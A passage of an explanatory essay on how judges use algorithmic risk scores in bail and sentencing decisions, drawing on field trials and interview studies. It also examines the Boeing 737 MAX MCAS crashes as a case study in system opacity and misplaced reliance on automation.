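An easier way for doctors to avoid blame is to agree with the system whenever it flags something. A radiologist who orders a needless biopsy can point to the flag, but overruling a correct flag leaves a record that a plaintiff's lawyer can show to a jury. If doctors reason this way, they will follow some recommendations they believe are wrong, and better training in recognising errors will not stop them. Whether they do so is still uncertain, and Sánchez classes the claim that AI leads doctors to order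 more defensive tests as an untested hypothesis.

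## What judges do with risk scores

Judges appear to follow risk scores less readily than doctors follow diagnostic advice. In the main field studies, judges changed some decisions after seeing a score but overrode the score in a large share of cases. In Pennsylvania, most of the judges in an interview study ignored the scores. Researchers have found little direct evidence of over-reliance in court, though it would be hard to detect.

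### Where a score enters a criminal case

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may wait for trial at home and whether he must first deposit money with the court (cash bail). He has not been convicted, so there is broad agreement that he should stay out of jail unless the risk is high. At this stage, judges ordinarily consider the risk that he will miss court and the risk that he will commit a new offence, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A score that estimates both risks covers much of what the judge has to decide.

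When a judge sentences a guilty person, risk is only one consideration beside the gravity of the crime, the offender's culpability and the prospect of rehabilitation, and philosophers dispute whether it should count at all. Courts have nevertheless allowed it, as Wisconsin's highest court did for COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 American states that used risk scores at sentencing. A parole board may later use another score when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Most of the field evidence concerns bail and sentencing, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

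### Bail decisions in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real court cases tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout included a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and criminal history.

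Imai and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases. The table combines their counts with those in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which used a slightly updated version of the same data.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge chose a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
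| Signature bond, followed by a new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The judge chose signature bonds equally often with and without the PSA, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect. But the judge did use it to some extent, because the judge's decisions matched its advice 5.6 percentage points more often when it was provided. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out. With the PSA, the judge imposed cash bail against its advice in 7.4% of cases instead of 9.4%, and granted a signature bond against its advice in 17.1% instead of 20.7%.

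The judge's decisions matched the PSA 75.5% of the time when the judge had seen it and almost 70% of the time when the judge had not, so the 75.5% figure greatly overstates the PSA's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's table gives that figure for cases decided without it.

To assess whether the PSA improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then offends, and cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Researchers can count only the first kind, because they can't observe how defendants who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

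Randomisation offers a way round this. Let *q* be the unknown share of defendants who would commit no offence if they received a signature bond. It should be about the same in both groups, since only the case number determined who was in which. The share who needlessly faced cash bail is then *q* minus the share who received a signature bond and did not offend. The total error rate is therefore:

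- Without the PSA: 22.4% + (*q* − 52.4%) = *q* − 30.0%
- With the PSA: 21.3% + (*q* − 53.1%) = *q* − 31.8%

Neither rate is known, but subtracting one from the other cancels *q*. The judge's error rate was just under 2 percentage points lower with the PSA. With groups of this size, a simple comparison cannot distinguish a difference of less than about 7 points from chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis found no significant improvement. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

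Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA's recommendations. No defendant in the trial was treated this way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, at least in this court, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about who would miss court and who would commit a violent offence. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge.

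### Bail decisions in Utah

A larger trial in four Utah counties found a clearer effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases in which judges made the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing. Judges had the PSA in about half of the cases. They released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they had the PSA and 18.3% when they did not. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

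Agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 points in Utah, from 42.3% to 48.3%. This is close to the increase in Dane County, so the comparison does not suggest that judges who never meet the defendant depend more on a score. The release rate changed because Utah judges who disagreed with the PSA were nearly always stricter than it recommended. Without the PSA, they required cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases and waived it against the recommendation in only 5.0%. Moving a little towards the PSA therefore made them more lenient overall.

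When judges could see that the PSA recommended release without cash bail, they still required cash bail in about 72% of cases. If the recommendations were sound, this is widespread under-reliance.

The Utah data do not settle whether they were sound. Within two years, 16.3% of defendants in the group without the PSA and 17.1% in the group with it had a new arrest or citation. The PSA thus let more people avoid cash bail without a clear rise in crime. Imai and colleagues find that the case for giving judges the PSA generally grows stronger the more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail, so someone who considers that harm trivial may not see a benefit.

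Observational studies are less reliable than these trials but cover more places. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 such studies, mostly of low quality, that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts introduced risk assessment. In Kentucky, a bail tool did not increase releases overall. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, explains that judges there ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew. Stevenson and Doleac add that much of this increase came from differences between regions in how much courts adopted the tool.

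### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison places, it set out to divert a quarter of non-violent offenders to probation or shorter sentences. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to identify candidates among people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. The score was the sum of points for factors such as age, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison.

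If the risk score fell below a cutoff, someone ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the first page of the judge's worksheet. The score appeared on a later page, but the worksheet included no estimate of how likely a person with that score was to reoffend.

Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. A point or two makes almost no difference to a person's risk, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they accepted the cutoff as state policy, rather than because they overestimated the score's accuracy.

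They were far from obedient, however. Only 44% of offenders with a recommendation for diversion received it.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders who were not eligible for the score to account for other trends. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores. They rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, apparently because judges took an empty box as a warning, although the policy's designers had meant the score only to reduce punishment. The average chance of going to jail or prison did not change.

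Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if judges had used jail and prison space for more dangerous people. The estimates suggest a rise of about one percentage point in the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years. Judges also used the scores less over time, which suggests that they did not find them helpful.

Part of the explanation is how judges treated young offenders. The score rated people under 23 as high risk, but courts have traditionally seen youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature. Relative to older offenders, young offenders' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points after the score was introduced, and their sentences became 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. Youth is one of the strongest predictors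 of crime, so by being lenient with young offenders, judges gave up some of the reduction in crime that the score was supposed to bring.

The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise reports no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. It adds that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Reformers could therefore disagree about whether the judges were right to override the scores, depending on whether they mainly want fewer people in prison or protection for young offenders.

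Virginia designed a separate risk score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for those with high scores, and offenders just above the first cutoff did receive sentences about 34% longer than those just below. But among people convicted of rape, the average sentence fell by about 24% after the score was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends damages a judge more than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who gives a short sentence can point to the low score if the offender reoffends, much as a radiologist who orders a needless biopsy can point to a flag on the scan. If this explanation is right, these judges were using the score to justify sentences they already preferred rather than deferring to it.

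Some of the effects in the study may be due to prosecutors rather than judges, because most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas and prosecutors had the scores while they negotiated. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparity across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate one. They did find an increase in the courts where the score had the most influence. Judges in those courts sentenced Black offenders more harshly than white offenders with the same score.

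### Why judges in Pennsylvania ignored the tool

Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing instrument in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 people about it, 15 of them judges and the others mainly probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The commission's own analysis found that the instrument had not affected sentences.

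Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool, so Pruss rejects distrust of algorithms as the explanation. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the most contested features one by one. An early version showed the judge a score and its place in a distribution. The final version showed a small box that contained either "Additional Information" or "NA". "Additional Information" meant that the judge should consider ordering a report on the offender's background. It appeared for both low-risk and high-risk offenders, so a judge who saw only the box could not tell them apart.

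Counties also had their own habits about when to order such reports, and judges received poor information about the new tool. Pruss wrote to 86 judges and 17% agreed to talk, so the sample is small and probably includes more judges interested in risk assessment than is typical. Her findings explain why this instrument failed, but they are weaker evidence about how the same judges would treat a clear score on the front page of a file.

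### Experiments with judges and other legal professionals

A score can also affect sentences unequally. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a controlled experiment with 340 judges who had experience of criminal sentencing. The same risk information made them less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. The judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction did not account for this. They evidently treated the score as one piece of evidence and interpreted it in light of what they already believed about the defendant. Over-reliance on the score would be a poor description of this error, because judges who relied on the score alone would have treated the two defendants alike.

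Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, tested whether the source of advice matters. Their 1,019 participants were mostly lawyers, paralegals and police, and fewer than 30 were judges. Participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed the second estimate at random to an experienced judge, an algorithm or a survey of people like the participant, but the estimate was the same whichever source they named.

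The researchers measured the weight of the advice, which is how far a participant moved towards it as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 40%, is advised 60% and settles on 45% gives the advice a weight of 0.25. In 79% of cases the weight was below 0.5, so participants generally preferred their own judgement. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, even though many expressed doubts about algorithms afterwards. One participant who objected that he had "no idea what it's calculating" still gave the algorithm's advice slightly more weight than advice from other sources.

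Many participants in the study by Kennedy and colleagues gave weight to advice from a source they claimed to distrust, as did the radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. But Kennedy and colleagues did not examine whether participants could tell good advice from bad, so their results show that the advice influenced participants, but not that participants relied on it too much. The short profiles also left out most of what a judge would learn in court.

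Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders could (*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, 2026). The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had.

### What a high rate of agreement would show

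In Spain, prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess inmates, and police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Officials reportedly depart very rarely from either system's assessments. This seems to contradict the American evidence, although most of the people who use these systems are not judges.

Near-total agreement is a reason to investigate, but officials might have reached most of the same conclusions alone. An official who both fills in the questionnaire and receives the rating can also create agreement by adjusting a doubtful answer until the rating matches her own view. The final record will then show perfect agreement, even though her view determined the rating. Stevenson and Doleac found no signs of such manipulation around the cutoffs in Virginia, but they had to examine the scores in detail to check.

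A fairer test would have officials record their own assessments before seeing the system's and compare the two, or withhold its rating in a random sample of cases. If agreement then fell from 95% to 60%, the system would clearly be changing decisions. Showing that the decisions were worse would require further evidence.

### Recommended sentences and language models

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have tried software that recommends a sentence, whereas a risk score leaves the judge to work out what the risk implies. A program that learns from past cases can predict the sentence that earlier judges would probably have imposed. Following its recommendation makes a judge more consistent with those judges, which may be valuable, but if they were too harsh, the recommended sentence will be too harsh as well.

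In another experiment, Kennedy and colleagues found that legal and police professionals gave an algorithm's recommended sentence as much weight as a judge's, but gave the most weight to recommendations from prosecutors and experienced probation officers. This fits older research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges who override an algorithm may therefore still be deferring to someone else, such as the prosecutor.

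Researchers know much less about judges who use language models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such models could in theory draw on clinical reports and other documents that existing scores don't use, but researchers would first have to show that the models' predictions were valid. The Dane County analysis tested a language model only as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser.

The trials of the PSA are a poor guide to how judges would use such a model, because the model's output may not be a recommendation. If a judge asks for a summary of a long file, the model may leave out a fact that favours the defendant. This would be an error of omission, like a screening program's failure to mark a tumour. Counting how often judges follow recommendations would not reveal it, because the judge would have received no recommendation.

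### Why over-reliance is harder to detect than in medicine

Over-reliance on high risk scores would cause errors that never appear in the records. A biopsy can expose a radiologist's mistake, but no comparable test shows that a judge jailed someone by mistake. If a judge accepts a mistaken high score and jails a harmless man, the man commits no crime while in jail, and the decision looks like a success. A mistaken release, however, leads to a visible crime and perhaps a headline.

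The selective labels problem is hard to solve because researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have offended at the same rate as released defendants with the same score. Judges also respond to things that no database records, such as a threat made in court, so the defendants they jail may be more dangerous than their scores indicate.

Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, relied on some judges being stricter than others. Because the court assigned cases at random, the defendants whom a strict judge jailed had counterparts whom a lenient judge released, and the researchers could observe what those counterparts did. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed had no such counterparts, so the researchers had to test several assumptions about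 them.

Such estimates also assume that judges and the algorithm have the same aim. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law required the judges in their data to consider only the defendant's risk. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this solves the problem, because a reluctance to jail teenagers probably affects bail decisions too. Some decisions counted as prediction errors may therefore be deliberate leniency.

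A judge could follow an accurate risk score in every case and still impose cash bail where it does no good. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types according to what they would do with and without cash bail. Some would not offend either way, some would offend either way, some would offend only without bail, and some would offend only because of it, for instance if time in jail cost them a job. A conventional risk score estimates what happens without cash bail, so it gives the same high rating to defendants whom bail would deter and to those who would offend either way.

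Reliance is also hard to measure in sentencing because the measures used in medicine require a right answer, and a sentencing decision may not have one. Suppose a judge in Virginia gives probation to a 20-year-old with a high risk score, and he later steals again. If the purpose of the sentence was to prevent crime, the judge relied too little on the score. If he deserved leniency because of his age, the sentence may still have been right despite the later theft. People would have to agree on what punishment is for before researchers could apply these measures to sentencing.

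## Opacity and the 737 MAX accidents

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 are better evidence about how people diagnose faults than about whether opacity makes them trust machines too much. Boeing had not told pilots about software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and 346 people died after it acted on false readings. The pilots did not defer to the software but fought it without knowing what it was.

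### Four sources of opacity

A system can be opaque for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished secrecy, lack of technical training and complexity.

COMPAS is the standard example of secrecy. Equivant treats how it calculates the scores as a trade secret. A judge who reads "high risk" therefore cannot find out how much the defendant's age or criminal record contributed, even though the formula is probably little more than a weighted sum. If a clerk enters the wrong number of earlier arrests, the defendant can point out the mistake but cannot show how much it raised his score. Equivant could fix this by publishing the weights, as the designers of the PSA have done.

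Publication does not help someone who lacks the training to understand what is published. A judge who has never studied statistics may find a logistic regression meaningless, even though a statistician can read it at a glance. The judge needs a course, a plain description or an expert witness.

Complexity is harder to overcome. The image classifiers that hospitals use are mostly deep networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of arithmetic that use millions of adjustable numbers. Even if a hospital obtained all of those numbers and hired the people who trained the network, those people might still be unable to explain why it estimated an 87% chance of cancer from one woman's mammogram.

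All three categories apply to people who know they are dealing with a system. The 737 MAX pilots faced another source of opacity. Nobody had told them that the system existed. Judges who know that a score comes from a secret formula can give it less weight or question the vendor, but the pilots could do neither. Similarly, if software reordered a radiologist's queue without her knowledge, she would not suspect that a scan had waited until evening because a program had rated it unimportant.

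Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. A deep network may be opaque even to its developers, but Boeing's engineers knew the rule they had written for the 737 MAX.

### How the software worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It followed a fixed rule that engineers had written, and it worked only when the pilots were flying manually. It was neither an autopilot nor artificial intelligence, though people often describe it as one or the other. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an otherwise detailed summary on an aviation safety website, wrongly states that the autopilot had to be on for MCAS to work.

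MCAS also moved part of the aircraft by itself rather than advising the pilots, who had to undo the movement if they disagreed with it.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the tendency by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that holds the nose up or down.

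Pilots normally trim the aircraft, meaning they adjust the stabiliser, with switches on the control column. The stabiliser stays where it is until someone or something moves it again, so in a badly trimmed aircraft the pilots have to keep pulling or pushing on the column to fly level.

The rule in the aircraft that Boeing originally delivered had five steps:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted.
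2. It compared the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor with a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about 10 seconds.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches. If the reading was still too high 5 seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

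With a working sensor, the process ends by itself once the nose comes down, the angle of attack falls and MCAS resets the stabiliser. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the reading never falls, so the fourth step never happens and the third and fifth repeat. Each time the pilots correct the trim, they have 5 seconds before MCAS starts to undo their correction.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. Comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault on all three flights described below.

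The opacity of MCAS therefore had nothing to do with complexity. A pilot could have learned its rule in a few minutes, and the rule was simpler than many of the points tables that count as interpretable models.

### The Lion Air crew who stopped the trim

The first of the three flights landed safely. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, this sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right.

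Other systems used the same reading, so one fault set off several alarms. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during take-off and continued for the whole flight. The captain's displays also showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

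The captain then moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim from the stabiliser. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the electric trim out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot travelling in the spare cockpit seat had recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do.

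None of them needed to know about MCAS to do this. Boeing's existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser" told pilots to use the cutout switches whatever the cause. By moving the switches back and forth, the captain had in effect tested the electric trim and found that it was the source of the trouble.

After landing, he reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. He could not name the system at fault because Boeing had not told pilots about it, but he could still have written that the stabiliser had moved on its own and that the switches had stopped it.

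### Lion Air 610

A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. The left sensor still read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker started again during take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, because the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim the nose down and the crew trimmed against it. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, so the crew had found a second way to stop it, perhaps by accident. They then retracted the flaps, although a pilot who knew this rule would have seen why the trimming had stopped and left them out.

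Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered every movement with the electric trim switches, though not fully in the last few cases. They were still using electric trim at the end, which means they had not used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

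On 10 March 2019, another MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Within seconds the left sensor was reading 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it was off again when MCAS first activated.

SKYbrary's account gives the stabiliser positions that made the aircraft so hard to control. The lower the number, the more strongly the stabiliser pushed the nose down.

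| Event | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS acted | 4.6 |
| MCAS trims down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| Captain trims up briefly, then MCAS trims down again | 0.4 |
| Captain trims up for longer | 2.3 |
| Crew use the cutout switches, and a third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3, drifting to 2.1 |
| Two brief inputs from the electric trim switches | 2.3 |
| Fourth MCAS command | 1.0 |

The crew used the same switches that had saved the earlier Lion Air flight, but the stabiliser was still far from its original position. For about two and a half minutes, both pilots had to pull on their control columns to keep the nose up. The engines remained at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating, and the forces on the controls grew with its speed. The pilots could no longer trim electrically, and the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the hand wheel would have taken too much force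 and time.

About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two short movements of the electric trim. The NTSB infers from these movements that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

Shortly before the electric trim came back, both pilots called out "left alpha vane", another name for the left angle-of-attack sensor. They had apparently worked out which part was broken, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast and too far out of trim for this to save them.

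### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before regulators approve an airliner, its manufacturer has to list how its systems could fail and rate how serious each failure would be. The rating determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would trim the forces away immediately and, if the nose-down trim was continuous, would identify it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist.

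The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, permitted these assumptions in its guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them for flight controls on all its models. They also support a reasonable argument for not telling pilots about every subsystem. An airliner has many subsystems, and a checklist that works whatever the cause spares the crew from finding the cause in an emergency. The first Lion Air crew's survival is some evidence for this view.

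The argument is weaker for MCAS, because its trimming was not continuous. It stopped after about 10 seconds, or as soon as a pilot pressed the trim switch, and began again later. A crew could easily think the trim was responding to them, and so fail to connect what they saw with the checklist for a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing explained that it wanted to measure the response to the movement regardless of its cause. It therefore did not simulate a faulty sensor, and the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude alerts.

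On the real flights, the stabiliser moved after the crew had already faced a stall warning and contradictory instruments for a minute or more. The simulator test measured how quickly pilots responded to the stabiliser movement alone, and Boeing assumed they would respond as quickly when other warnings were active. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from those Boeing had assumed.

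The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop standards for tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. Such a tool might only indicate which of several checklists to do first, without explaining the mechanism of the failure. This differs from the explanations people usually demand of AI systems.

### What Boeing withheld

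The House committee investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" that included hiding the existence of MCAS from pilots. A 2013 internal email describes a plan to present MCAS as part of an older trim function, which the committee interpreted as an attempt to avoid stricter certification and additional pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

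Boeing also had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In a flight simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. One pilot's reaction is weak evidence of the average, but it should have prompted Boeing to test more pilots, especially since an airline crew would be less prepared for such a failure than a test pilot. The committee acknowledges that Boeing had no duty to share the result with the FAA or its customers.

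The MAX was supposed to display an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing knew this and kept delivering them without telling the FAA or the pilots. A working alert would not have revealed that MCAS existed, but it could have helped crews or mechanics suspect the faulty sensor sooner.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report, so readers may discount adjectives such as "inexcusable", but the emails and the test record do not depend on the staff's politics. Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the rules. The committee responds that the rules are at fault if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months.

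### Maintenance and crew performance

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, lists nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air 610 crash, including maintenance, the crew's performance and Boeing's design. Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, describe the finding as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. They add that the crash happened partly because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the automated flight controls.

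The maintenance failures were serious. After the crash, the FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor because its record-keeping was faulty and it had not shown that it had adequate equipment and qualified staff. The mechanic in Denpasar supplied photographs as proof of his work, but investigators found they showed a different aircraft. If the previous captain had recorded his use of the cutout switches, the next crew would have had a written record of the remedy, though still no explanation of the fault.

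Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. Lion Air had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, but the captain of flight 610 had over 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. The captain of the Ethiopian flight had 8,122 hours in total and generally above-average training records, though his first officer had only 361 hours.

Given these other failures, the deaths cannot be attributed to non-disclosure alone. The failures do not excuse the design, though, because a good safety system should tolerate a bad sensor and an imperfect crew response, both of which will occur sooner or later.

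### The bulletin before the second crash

The Ethiopian accident is harder to attribute to opacity, because Boeing had already told pilots much of what they needed to know. Boeing issued a bulletin for the MAX operating manual on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Ethiopian Airlines added both to its manuals.

The bulletin's opening text explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause nose-down trim in bursts of up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse this with the trim switches, but it might start again 5 seconds after they let go. The bulletin told them to use both cutout switches to end the cycle. The text described the behaviour accurately but did not name MCAS or explain why an airliner would behave this way. It also warned that the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit unless the crew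 fully counteracted the movement and used the cutout switches. The crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches but did not fully counteract the movement.

In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau puts almost all the blame on Boeing. According to SKYbrary's summary, the probable cause was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands. The ten contributing factors include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the missing disagreement alert and computer-based training that did not cover MCAS. On this account, reading a few paragraphs in a manual could not replace simulator practice. Boeing also failed to answer the airline's safety questions.

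The NTSB published a response within days. It agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. It wanted the report to name the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust as additional causes. It also criticised the airline for failing to prepare its pilots to carry out the bulletin's instructions, and attributed the sensor damage to a collision with a foreign object.

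Both bodies had national interests to consider, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is an American company. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), which belongs to neither country, accepts the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but objects to the treatment of the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS activated. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the BEA and the NTSB both accuse the Ethiopian investigators of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders.

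The BEA's point about timing matters because ignorance of MCAS cannot explain mistakes the pilots made before it acted. When the stick shaker started, they did not carry out the manoeuvre for an approaching stall or the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The stall warning was false, but they could not have known that at first. The procedures would also have directed their attention to speed and thrust, which later mattered a great deal.

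The accounts are less contradictory than they look. The aircraft was probably recoverable in the first minute or two and became steadily less so as its speed rose. The Ethiopian investigators emphasise how it got into that state, while the NTSB and the BEA emphasise the crew's chances to recover it. Even if the critics are entirely right about the crew, the design still matters, because the NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that experts generally want aircraft designed to limit the consequences of human error.

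### Whose reliance was misplaced

The pilots did not over-rely on MCAS. It gave them no advice, and they resisted what it did. The crew of Lion Air 610 reversed its trim inputs more than 20 times. The pilots in the earlier simulator study, who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, are a far better example of automation bias.

The most plausible case of over-reliance in either accident involves a different system, the autopilot. The Ethiopian captain repeatedly tried to engage it while the stick shaker was active, which the BEA counts as a contributing factor because it went against procedure. But pilots know their autopilot well, so opacity is an unlikely reason for his choice. Boeing's training manual recommended using automation to reduce workload in an emergency, and the company's new bulletin stated that the trim problem occurred only in manual flight. A pilot who remembered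 the bulletin could sensibly have concluded that the autopilot would protect him.

Non-disclosure made diagnosis harder. The crew of Lion Air 610 had no reason to connect the trimming with the position of the flaps, and the captain of the previous flight could not have told the mechanics which system to examine. Yet a diagnosis was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. The previous crew landed safely without knowing why the stabiliser was moving. The Ethiopian pilots had read, or at least had access to, a description of the fault, and they named the broken sensor before they died. Three flights are too few to separate the effect of information from the effects of experience, luck and a helpful colleague in the spare seat.

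In the clearest case of misplaced reliance, Boeing's engineers accepted a system that could act on one faulty sensor because they counted on pilots to notice and correct any malfunction. But they had not told those pilots about the system, and they had tested the expected response without the alarms that would accompany the fault. A result from their own test pilot should also have worried them.

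Hospitals can make the same mistake without concealing anything. An administrator may accept a classifier that is wrong fairly often because a radiologist checks every image. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that even very experienced radiologists would miss many of its errors. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch these errors needs to measure how many they catch on an ordinary busy day, amid other alerts and interruptions.

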